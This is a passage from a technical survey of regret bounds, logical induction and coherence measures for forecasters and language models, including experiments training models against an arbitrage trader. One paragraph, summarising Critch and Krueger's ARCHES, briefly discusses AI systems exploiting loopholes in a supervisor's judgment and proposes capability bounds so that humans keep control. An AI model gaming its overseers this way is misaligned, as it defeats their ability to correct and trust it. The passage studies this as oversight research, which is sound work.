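Since traps can rule out low regret in each environment, a designer could instead look for the policy with the highest expected reward under some prior over environments. Without traps, polynomial-time methods come close to this optimum for some simple priors, such as those over environments with few states in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. But when traps are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, as Kosoy notes, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. This holds even if the agent considers only a few hypotheses, each describing a small deterministic environment.

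One of Kosoy's proposed ways around this is to start with actions already known to be safe. The agent explores these, then any further safe actions it discovers, and is compared only with policies that use safe actions it could have discovered. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) instead lets the learner abstain when it is unsure. Its cautious algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, even though one action can do irreparable harm and there is no mentor to ask. The paper also proves two impossibility results about how much caution a learner needs and what caution can achieve.

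*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on a choice between two options, one of which could be a trap with a tempting reward. Bayesian agents whose prior wrongly treated the world as mostly safe kept choosing the trap, often with catastrophic results. An agent that planned for the worst case over a set of possible distributions avoided this, but it had substantially higher regret than the Bayesian agents in a fairly safe setting.

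### The password game

Excluding traps is not enough for a good regret bound. In Kosoy's second example, an agent types binary digits into a terminal. A wrong password sends it back to the start, so no mistake is permanent. The right password takes it to a state where it receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it chooses to stay.

A password of n binary digits takes about n bits to describe, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to any other in about n steps. But the only way to find the password is to try candidates one after another, which takes on the order of 2ⁿ tries, or about 10¹² for n = 40.

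No learner can guarantee a regret bound that grows only polynomially with the description length K and the travel time τ, such as K × τ × √T. With K and τ both about 40, this bound would allow a regret of 1.6 billion after 10¹² steps. By then the learner has made 25 billion tries of 40 digits each, enough to test about 2% of the passwords. Unless it has been lucky, its regret relative to someone who knows the password is nearly 10¹². Changing the powers of K and τ does not help, because the number of n-digit passwords, 2ⁿ, eventually outgrows any polynomial in n.

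A forecaster loses little by not knowing 40 bits in advance, because a mixture that gives a 40-bit program a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ has at most 28 nats more loss than that program. After each round, the forecaster can also score every predictor in the mixture, whereas the agent at the terminal learns only whether the one password it typed was right.

Every policy of the form "type these 40 digits, then stay" is efficient, so a learner that competes with all efficient policies must compete with all of these. Kosoy and Pathak explain that, in general, regret grows with the square root of the number of policies when nothing is assumed about how actions lead to rewards. With 2⁴⁰ policies, √(2⁴⁰ × T) is smaller than T only after about 10¹² rounds, which is roughly when a learner would find the password anyway.

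### Actions that keep their promises

Another approach is to have a logical inductor, a forecaster that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, estimate the reward of each action, and have the agent take the action with the highest estimate. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) reject this approach because it depends on counterfactual claims, or claims about what would happen if the agent did something it doesn't do. If the agent never takes an action because it wrongly expects the action to go badly, it never sees an outcome that would correct the mistake.

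Their own theory judges an agent only by rewards it actually receives. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, states an estimate of its reward, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward for it. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
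2. It does not reject hypotheses without evidence. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by following its recommendations. On those tests, the total of rewards minus promises must fall toward minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a ticket that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π in round t. The sure payment alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. The payment always matches the promise, so from some round on, the agent's estimate has to be at least the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the ticket pays 0.5 on average, so each test improves the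 hypothesis's record by 0.01 on average, and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. Nor can the agent keep rejecting hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.5 in even ones. Since it is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn 0.55 on average. Always taking the sure payment earns 0.45, and always taking the ticket earns 0.5. To earn 0.55, the agent must take the sure payment when it is 0.6 and the ticket when the payment is 0.3, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

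Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If one option's rewards are pseudorandom with a known average, the agent receives at least that average in the long run. If an efficient program can identify an option whose reward is always at least some amount, the agent receives at least that amount on average.

The construction uses an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but each also gets a small allowance every round, such as 1/(t × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round t. Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so it keeps getting further chances, while the total allowance per round shrinks to zero. With this example, the allowances total less than 24 after a million rounds.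 The agent's total overestimation is limited to the same amount, so its estimates are too high by at most 0.000024 on average.

The agent has to be slower than its hypotheses, but only slightly. If the hypotheses run in time proportional to t³, the agent can run in t³ times a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's own program, recommend an option other than the one the agent is about to choose, and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. For the same reason, no polynomial-time agent can cover all polynomial-time hypotheses, just as no polynomial-time market for arithmetic can be a logical inductor.

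### When the agent's choice affects the rewards

The theory also applies when others predict the agent. For example, an agent may repeatedly be offered two options. The first always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on that offer and 0 otherwise. Taking the first earns 0.5 when the second would supposedly have paid 1, and taking the second earns nothing when the first would have paid 0.5, so an agent that doesn't randomize has regret of 0.5 per round either way. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option almost always, because a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.5 is always right.

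An agent that can randomise independently of the environment can achieve low regret here, but low regret is not always desirable. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, the rewards depend on the agent's probability p of choosing option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always chooses option 1 earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25, the least possible. Ranking whole programs by what they earn, in the spirit of bounded optimality, favours always choosing option 1.

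In games, the theory allows cooperation that ordinary regret minimisation rules out. Suppose two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each receive 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Regret learners end up defecting, but two boundedly rational inductive agents can cooperate nearly all the time. For example, each agent might estimate its reward at 0.5 and consider a hypothesis that recommends defecting, with a promised reward of 1. In the construction behind the theorem, the agent tests this hypothesis only in occasional rounds in which the other player also defects. It receives 0.3 in those rounds instead of the promised 1, so it may go on rejecting the hypothesis.

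This also reveals a weakness, because the agent can test a hypothesis only in rounds that are unfavourable to it. The theorem guarantees each player only the reward it could secure against the worst opponent, which is 0.3 here. Nearly any pattern of play that gives both players more than 0.3 is possible, so players that meet the criterion may cooperate but need not.

The theory leaves out long-term planning. Agents learn to maximise the reward of the current round, whatever this does to later rounds. If an agent falls into a trap where every option gives zero reward forever, it can still meet both conditions, because any hypothesis that predicts more will fail its tests. The criterion avoids the impossibility result for traps because it doesn't count the loss from falling into one. It also guarantees good behaviour only in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with bounded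 optimality. A bounded-optimal program performs well from the start but is usually hard to find, whereas a general method exists for constructing their agents.

### Does regret on reward capture reasoning about logic?

In a 2019 online exchange, Demski and Kosoy disagreed about whether a theory of agents needs anything like logical induction. Demski argued that although an agent wants reward, it can learn a lot from predicting what it will see, even in situations where it has not yet acted. It can likewise learn from reasoning, even about situations it has not yet observed. Someone who knows the rules of chess can improve by thinking through possible games before playing any. A standard regret bound measures only rewards, so Demski worried that it leaves out what prediction and reasoning contribute.

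Kosoy preferred to specify what an algorithm should achieve and leave open how it works. The algorithms Kosoy used to prove regret bounds on reward build models of the environment, so prediction has a clear justification. Kosoy was not convinced that formal logic had one.

Kosoy offered a way to express part of Demski's idea. In Kosoy's example, an agent is connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. It learns from experience that some part of its environment behaves like a short but slow program. In its spare time, it discovers that a longer program gives the same answers much faster, so it can get them soon enough to act on them. Learning the long program directly from the environment would have taken far more observations. A suitable regret bound would count observations of the world and runs of programs separately, but Kosoy had not worked out the details.

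Demski and Kosoy disagreed less by the end. Demski said that logical induction had clarified how mathematicians can form reasonable conjectures, and granted that whether it improves learning from reward is a different question. Kosoy said that logical induction had encouraged the move to incomplete models, which describe only some regularities in the environment, but that logic was not the important part. By 2023, the connected computer was one of the research directions in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Kosoy objects there that logical induction concerns beliefs instead of goals, gives no useful rates of convergence, and learns from a fixed stream of theorems, whereas an efficient agent would choose which programs to run. Demski's example of the chess player supports a measure that counts thinking separately from experience, but it does not show that the thinking has to consist of proofs.

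### Regret bounds with and without limits on computation

The recent regret bounds from this programme are for agents with incomplete models. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) give the example of a household robot that can predict how objects move but not what people will do. Such a model gives a set of possible distributions for each action, and an adversary may pick any of them in each round.

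They compare the learner with the best reward that someone who knew the right model could guarantee. Suppose that one action yields 0.6 under every distribution the model allows, while another yields between 0.3 and 0.9. The benchmark is then 0.6 per round, so a learner that always takes the first action has no regret, even if the second would have yielded 0.9 every time. Matching the best action in hindsight is a stronger standard, but for some problems with many steps, regret against it has to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

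In one result, Appel and Kosoy bound the regret of a learner that repeats a task of H steps, starting afresh each time, with S possible states and A actions. Over T repetitions, the regret is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For H = 10, S = 10, A = 4 and a million repetitions, that is about 630,000, compared with 3.4 million for the best earlier bound. The learner makes its estimates by imitating a prediction market. Its computing time is unlimited, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve a similar bound.

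Kosoy and Pathak do limit computation, in a narrower setting. The learner chooses an action from a ball and observes an outcome in another ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. Unknown linear equations restrict the average outcome for each action, and the adversary controls the rest. The learner keeps a region of outcomes that it considers possible and picks the action with the best worst-case reward over that region. It repeats the action until the average outcome is clearly inconsistent with the region, and then enlarges the region. Over T rounds, it needs about log T enlargements, runs in polynomial time, and has a regret of about √T. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T. For a million rounds, this lowers the bound from about 10,000 to 1,000, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

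Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) or the ball of actions with a general flat-sided shape. Even someone who knew the true equations could not then find the best action efficiently. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy once the equations are known, but learning to act well is still hard.

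This limits the learner's computing time, but the benchmark is still a guaranteed reward rather than the performance of every polynomial-time policy. The equations also stay the same from round to round, so no action can be a trap. *Stringological Sequence Prediction I*, from the same programme, limits both time and memory and bounds the number of mistakes, but its algorithms only predict sequences.

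## Do the standards constrain AI systems that can be built?

The logical induction criterion and Kosoy's definition of an optimal estimator both describe what happens as a day number or a question size grows without bound. Neither applies directly to a deployed language model, which has fixed weights and answers a finite number of questions.

### Fixed models and asymptotic criteria

Changing a reasoner's answers on finitely many days, or for finitely many question sizes, does not affect whether it meets either standard. A complete record of the probabilities a model gave over ten years would therefore be compatible with both standards, even if the model had given 40% to a claim and 40% to its negation every day.

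The term "polynomial time" also doesn't distinguish fast from slow among fixed models, because each accepts inputs only up to some maximum length. If a model reads and writes at most a million tokens (words or parts of words), its running time never exceeds some constant, and a constant is a polynomial. Every fixed model therefore runs in polynomial time. So does every program compared with it on the same inputs, even one that looks up its answers in a table with more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The distinction applies only to an infinite series of systems, such as a design that engineers could scale up to any size, and a theorem about the whole series would still allow any single member to behave badly.

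Finite guarantees, such as regret bounds, can fail on a finite record. But they follow from how a particular algorithm computes its forecasts, and language models don't compute their answers that way.

Garrabrant and colleagues did not design their algorithm for practical use, but they hope it will be useful in the same way as Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction. The basic idea of that method, consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones, also works well in practice with a small number of predictors. The researchers suggest choosing a limited domain and a collection of very fast traders, then using gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, to find prices at which the traders' orders roughly balance. They wrote that experiments would be needed to find out whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns.

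Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, later pointed out another gap. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a review of 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, Critch and Krueger (2020) credit logical inductors with many desirable properties. But they complain that the theory sets no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimates of how much computation a task requires. They want such bounds mainly for oversight. A supervisor must be able to notice when an AI system exploits loopholes in the supervisor's judgment, so a lower bound on the supervisor's abilities and an upper bound on the system's would help. With sharp upper bounds, people could also limit AI systems' computing power to a level at which humans keep control.

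The logical induction criterion excludes reasoners that leave unlimited profits to efficient traders, but it sets no upper bound on how good a reasoner can be. Optimal estimators come closer to what Critch and Krueger ask for. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm predicts a hard-core bit noticeably better than chance, which is a limit on capability. But this limit is also asymptotic, so it doesn't determine what a particular computer can do with strings of 200 bits. Critch and Krueger add that a theory that predicts capabilities would speed up AI development by making many machine learning experiments unnecessary. They are unsure whether that would raise or lower the overall risk.

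### Traders that combine a few sentences

A betting standard can constrain a fixed model if it specifies which bets count and how much profit is acceptable. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits traders by the number of sentences they combine instead of by their running time. A trader may buy or sell at most one share in total, divided among at most k sentences that stand in some simple logical relation. With k = 2, it can bet on a claim and its negation, or on two phrasings of the same claim. With k = 3, it can also bet on "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". A model's exploitability at level k is the largest profit that such a trader can guarantee, whichever sentences are true. Dragonevskiy proposes that a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if its exploitability at level k is at most ε.

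Suppose a model gives 40% to a claim and 40% to its negation. The trader buys half a share of each for 40 cents in total and receives 50 cents, so the exploitability is 0.1. Raising each price by 10 cents makes the prices coherent, and no smaller change is enough. The largest guaranteed profit always equals the smallest margin within which one can adjust all the prices to make them coherent. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, computes both. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this measure doesn't need a sequence of days, so a single list of prices can fail it.

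A model may pass at level 2 and fail at level 3. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each voted for one of two candidates, and the model is certain of three claims: Ann and Bob voted differently, Bob and Carol voted differently, and Ann and Carol voted differently. Any two of these claims can be true together, so no two-sentence trader can profit. But at least two of the three must have voted the same way, so at most two of the claims are true. A trader who sells a third of a share in each claim receives $1 and owes at most 67 cents.

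For any fixed k, a computer can check all the permitted combinations in time polynomial in the number of sentences. Checking whether prices are fully coherent is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level. This does not follow, because being coherent can be easy even when checking coherence is hard, as it is for the earlier reasoner who arbitrarily assigns true or false to every propositional letter. Being coherent does become hard if the reasoner must also be certain of a given list of formulas, because it then has to find out whether they can all be true together. The hardness result is also asymptotic, and a computer can usually check a dozen or so related claims for full coherence immediately.

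### Two phrasings of one question

Dragonevskiy also argues that the way language models learn makes them incoherent. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text under log loss. Suppose half the texts come from writers who assert some claim and half from writers who deny it. The first group writes formally 80% of the time, and the second 20%. A perfect predictor then assigns the claim a probability of 80% in a formal text and 20% in an informal one.

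Both numbers are correct predictions of what the text will assert. But if a user treats them as probabilities that the claim is true, a trader can sell a share at 80 cents in a formal conversation, buy one at 20 cents in an informal one, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. If the trader can trade only one share in total, counting both purchases and sales, the profit is 30 cents. More data or a larger model would not help, because the predictor already predicts the text perfectly.

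The problem is that what training rewards doesn't match what users need. Dragonevskiy agrees that in the training texts, style is evidence about who is writing, so the model is right to take it into account there. But users choose freely how to phrase a question, and their choice is no evidence about the claim.

In the same example, whether an estimator is optimal depends on the function it estimates. If the function is what the text will assert, the perfect predictor is optimal even though its estimates for the two styles differ by 60 percentage points. If the function is whether the claim is true, an estimator with such gaps is not optimal when the two styles are equally common for true claims and for false ones. Another efficient estimator could put each question in both styles and average the two estimates, which would reduce the average squared error by a quarter of the squared gap,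 or 0.09.

Before training any models, Dragonevskiy checked whether existing ones were incoherent enough to justify the project. The test covered Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. It used 600 groups of related claims, some about real capitals, mountains and rivers and others about fictional things. Each claim appeared as a yes-or-no question in Russian, a true-or-false question in English and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy took the model's probability for a claim from the first token of its answer. Under a rule written before the test, the project would end if the median exploitability was below 0.05 for every model.

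The medians were 0.024, 0.000 and 0.0001 for the three Qwen models in order of size, and 0.019 for SmolLM3. By the rule, incoherence within a single format was negligible. Dragonevskiy accepted this result for the planned measure, then looked for incoherence elsewhere in the data.

Traders made the largest profits by comparing formats. A trader who bet on the difference between the Russian yes-or-no answer and the English true-or-false answer gained 0.151 on average against the smallest Qwen model, 0.021 against the middle one, 0.064 against the largest, and 0.070 against SmolLM3. A profit of 0.151 means the two answers differed by 30 percentage points on average. For 13% of claims, the largest model's answers differed by more than 50 points. Another weak point was pairs of a claim and its negation. In Russian, the smallest model's median exploitability on these pairs was 0.472, close to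 the maximum of 0.5, so it typically gave nearly the same extreme answer to both. The overall median does not show this because it includes many kinds of claims on which the models did well.

The largest model failed mainly on certain subjects. Its median exploitability in bets on negations and rephrasings was 0.000 for capitals and for who is older than whom, but 0.428 for mountain heights and 0.482 for river lengths. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the model's answers being unstable where it does not know the facts.

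The differences between formats fit the argument about formal and informal texts but do not test it. Dragonevskiy found them only after the planned analysis. The argument is also about perfect predictors of text, whereas these models had been further trained to follow instructions. Taking a probability from a single token can also easily go wrong. Dragonevskiy discarded a first run because one of the answer letters matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers, and later excluded the numbered choices because they barely agreed with the other formats.

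### Forecasts whose outcomes are unknown

A guaranteed profit doesn't depend on the outcome, so bets of this kind can also assess forecasts about the distant future. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) introduces an arbitrage metric that does this. Forecasts are treated as prices in a market where a trader who moves a price from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not. The metric is the largest profit the trader can guarantee by moving the prices of a few related events.

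If a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, the metric is about 0.01, the lowest value that Paleka and colleagues count as a violation. If the forecaster gives 89% and 1%, the total is again off by 10 points, but the metric is about 0.057 because the logarithm penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Dragonevskiy's measure would be 0.05 in both cases.

They applied ten such checks to several models. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini violated the check for negations on 58% of pairs built from questions on forecasting sites and 52% of pairs built from news articles. Some checks predicted accuracy well. Across forecasters, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities correlated with squared error at 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions. For negations, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

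Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, search for the best combination of bets on a whole set of events instead of checking one rule at a time. They gave fifteen models a stock's last sixty daily returns and asked about its return on the next trading day. They divided the returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "between −1 and 1", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

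In one set of answers, a model assigned probabilities of 40.00% to a stock return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The last probability should equal the sum of the other two, 78.33%. A trader who buys a third of a share in each of the narrower events and sells a third of a share in the wider one makes a profit of 0.011, whatever the stock does.

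Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The models' average squared errors were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91, but of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Some models had training data from after the dates tested (August to December 2025), which may have improved their accuracy scores. A model that had memorised the returns would also have been perfectly coherent.

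Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. When they added an irrelevant remark, the profit usually rose, in some cases about tenfold. In one of the worst remarks, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Even a mention of a phone battery at 70% had a significant effect. Since 95% of answers were identical in all five repetitions, randomness was not the main cause.

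GPT-OSS-120B was therefore nearly coherent within one conversation and less coherent across several, much as Dragonevskiy's models were less coherent across formats. This makes it harder to apply a market standard to a language model. A logical inductor assigns one price to each sentence each day, but a language model may give a different probability when the wording or context changes, so anyone applying the standard first has to decide which of the model's answers count as prices.

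### Why a coherent forecaster can be wrong

Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. No trader can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, because the trader would have to profit in every possible outcome, including the one the forecaster expects. Dragonevskiy makes the same point about a consistent believer in a flat Earth.

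The logical induction criterion is stricter, because a trader can profit from a false certainty once the deductive process has released the answer. The experiments with language models apply the part of the criterion about relations between claims, but not the part that ties prices to the truth. They use the idea of a limited trader, but measure something closer to de Finetti's Dutch book.

Dragonevskiy later added a score for how far each probability was from 50%, with 0 for 50%, 0.92 for 99% and 1 for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, although an honest probability for claims about fictional things would have been about 50%. A trader who compares phrasings of a claim can't profit from a model that gives them all 100%, even if the claim is false. The median exploitability of 0.0001 therefore reflects, at least in part, near-total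 confidence rather than good judgment. The smallest Qwen model scored between about 0.3 and 0.7. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, so this overconfidence may be specific to some families of models.

As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster can also pass their checks for negations and rephrased questions by answering 50% to everything. They tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by asking it related questions and replacing its answers with the consistent ones an arbitrageur would choose. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on other checks.

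That is consistent with the theorem that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, as measured by squared distance, lowers their total squared error whatever the truth is. For example, changing 60% for a claim and 60% for its negation to 50% for each reduces the total from 0.52 to 0.50. But if the claim is true, its own squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the total falls only because the error on the negation falls by more. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a better answer to the particular question a user asks. The reduction in total error is also small when the incoherence is small.

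Dragonevskiy tried a correction of this kind, without training, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of phrasings.

### Training a model against a trader

Dragonevskiy also used gradient descent to train language models to leave less profit for a single trader, who bets on negations and on differences between formats. Of the work covered here, this is the closest to the experiment that Garrabrant and colleagues suggested in 2016, in which gradient descent would find prices that balance the orders of many traders rather than change a model's weights. The best bets for Dragonevskiy's trader follow from a simple formula, so at first the trader did not have to learn anything.

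The first experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four runs trained it only to answer factual questions, and four others also penalised it for the trader's profit. The penalty reduced the median exploitability on new negation pairs from 0.331 to 0.003. But two of the four runs with the penalty collapsed, and the model did no better than chance on questions that required it to chain comparisons. Dragonevskiy found that a collapsed model could either give 50% to everything or give extreme answers that were mutually consistent but had little relation to the truth. A penalty for incoherence alone does not distinguish these answers from good forecasts.

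The second experiment added a calibration term, a squared-error penalty on those claims in the bets whose truth Dragonevskiy knew. It gave the model a reason to be right as well as consistent, much as the deductive process does for a logical inductor. Each version had ten runs. A later experiment used the calibration term without the trader to separate their effects:

| Training | Exploitability on negations (median) | Profit between formats (average) |
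|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and calibration term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, calibration term and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The whole procedure reduced exploitability on negations by a factor of about 190 compared with training on facts alone. The calibration term accounts for a factor of 2.4, because it pulls a true claim toward 1 and its negation toward 0, and the trader adds a factor of about 80. The calibration term alone did not reduce exploitability between formats, so the reduction there is due to the trader. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8% with the trader and 83.2% with neither the trader nor the calibration term. Eight of the ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's test for collapse, and one of the other two narrowly failed.

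After training against two-sentence traders, exploitability on three-sentence chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C" fell in all ten runs, from 0.0036 in the original model to an average of 0.0015. Dragonevskiy had predicted no improvement, which is what would happen if the training taught only two-sentence patterns. In the first experiment, exploitability on claims joined by "and" did not clearly change. A test with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, used a Russian form of negation that had not appeared in training. Exploitability was 0.126 without the trader and 0.0052 with it. On the familiar wording, the trained model's exploitability was below 0.00001, so part of what it had learned was specific to the wording.

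The 7-billion-parameter model was harder to train with the same settings. Exploitability on negations fell from 0.118 to 0.000 and the trader's profit between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four more runs, with either a weaker penalty for the trader's profit or a stronger calibration term, all avoided collapse, but four runs are too few to show how reliable the new settings are.

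In these experiments, the trader is told which claims are related. To relax this requirement, Dragonevskiy replaced the formula with a small neural network that had to divide its budget among eight possible bets. Four were genuine, and four were decoys that paired unrelated claims and could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its budget on the genuine bets, up from about 50%, and the language model trained against it became about as coherent as with the formula. A practical trader would need to identify related claims itself, because ordinary text doesn't mark them.

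Choosing among eight bets is far from competing with every efficient trader. When a trained trader finds no more profit, another trader might, and cryptography provides cases in which an efficient test exists but no efficient learner can find it. The experiments show that gradient descent can remove the incoherence that a specified trader exploits, and that some of the improvement extends to related patterns. They do not show that the model has any of the guarantees that Garrabrant and colleagues prove for logical inductors.

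### Predictions about one's own future predictions

A forecaster can also be incoherent over time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain on Friday, but expects to change this to 80% if the air pressure falls overnight and to 20% if it rises, and considers both equally likely. The later forecasts average 50%, which doesn't match the current forecast of 60%.

A bookie can exploit this difference. Today the bookie sells the forecaster a ticket on rain for 60 cents, and they make a side bet that pays the forecaster 30 cents if the pressure rises and costs the forecaster 30 cents if it falls. The next day, the bookie buys the ticket back at the forecaster's new price, which is 20 cents if the pressure rose and 80 cents if it fell. Including the side bet, the forecaster ends up with 50 cents either way, 10 cents less than the ticket cost.

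Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors avoid this kind of incoherence in the long run, because the price of a sentence comes to match the logical inductor's expectation of its price on a chosen later day. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measures the same property in existing models. If D is the largest difference between the current and the expected later probability of any event, a bookie can be certain of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's wealth. In the example, D is 0.1, so the loss is about 9%.

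Their main measure also accounts for how much the model's predictions normally change. They draw imaginary data from the model's own predictions, let the model update on the data, and repeat this many times. The incoherence ratio is the squared average change divided by the variance of the changes. In the example, the forecast rises by 20 points or falls by 40, so the average change is −0.1, the variance is 0.09 and the ratio is 0.11. A coherent model has a ratio of zero because its changes average zero.

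Reason and colleagues also use a gambler to test for incoherence. The gambler starts with $1 and in each round bets up to half its wealth that the prediction will move in the same direction as in earlier rounds. If the model is coherent, these bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. If it does reach $20, the tester can stop and reject the claim that the model is coherent. A fixed model can therefore fail this betting criterion after a finite number of rounds, with a known risk of error. If the gambler never reaches $20, the model may still be incoherent, because its incoherence may be too small or of a kind the gambler cannot detect.

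Their experiments, which did not include language models, again showed that accurate models can be incoherent. On seven of eight datasets, at least one of the two versions of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, had the lowest log loss. On all five classification datasets, TabPFN's incoherence ratio was at least about ten times that of a simpler approximate Bayesian method, which was usually less accurate. Conversely, a model that updates exactly by Bayes' rule from wrong assumptions is perfectly coherent but may predict badly.

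Incoherence can also affect decisions, such as which data to collect next. Researchers often choose the data that should most reduce a model's uncertainty, using one of several formulas that agree if the model is coherent. With eight approximate models, Reason and colleagues found that two of these formulas chose different data in 26% to 80% of cases. The incoherence ratio tracked how far incoherence distorted the choice, but not how much harm a different choice did, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy. In one regression problem, with the same approximate model, one formula chose worse data than random selection, and the other chose data almost as good as those chosen with an exact Bayesian model.
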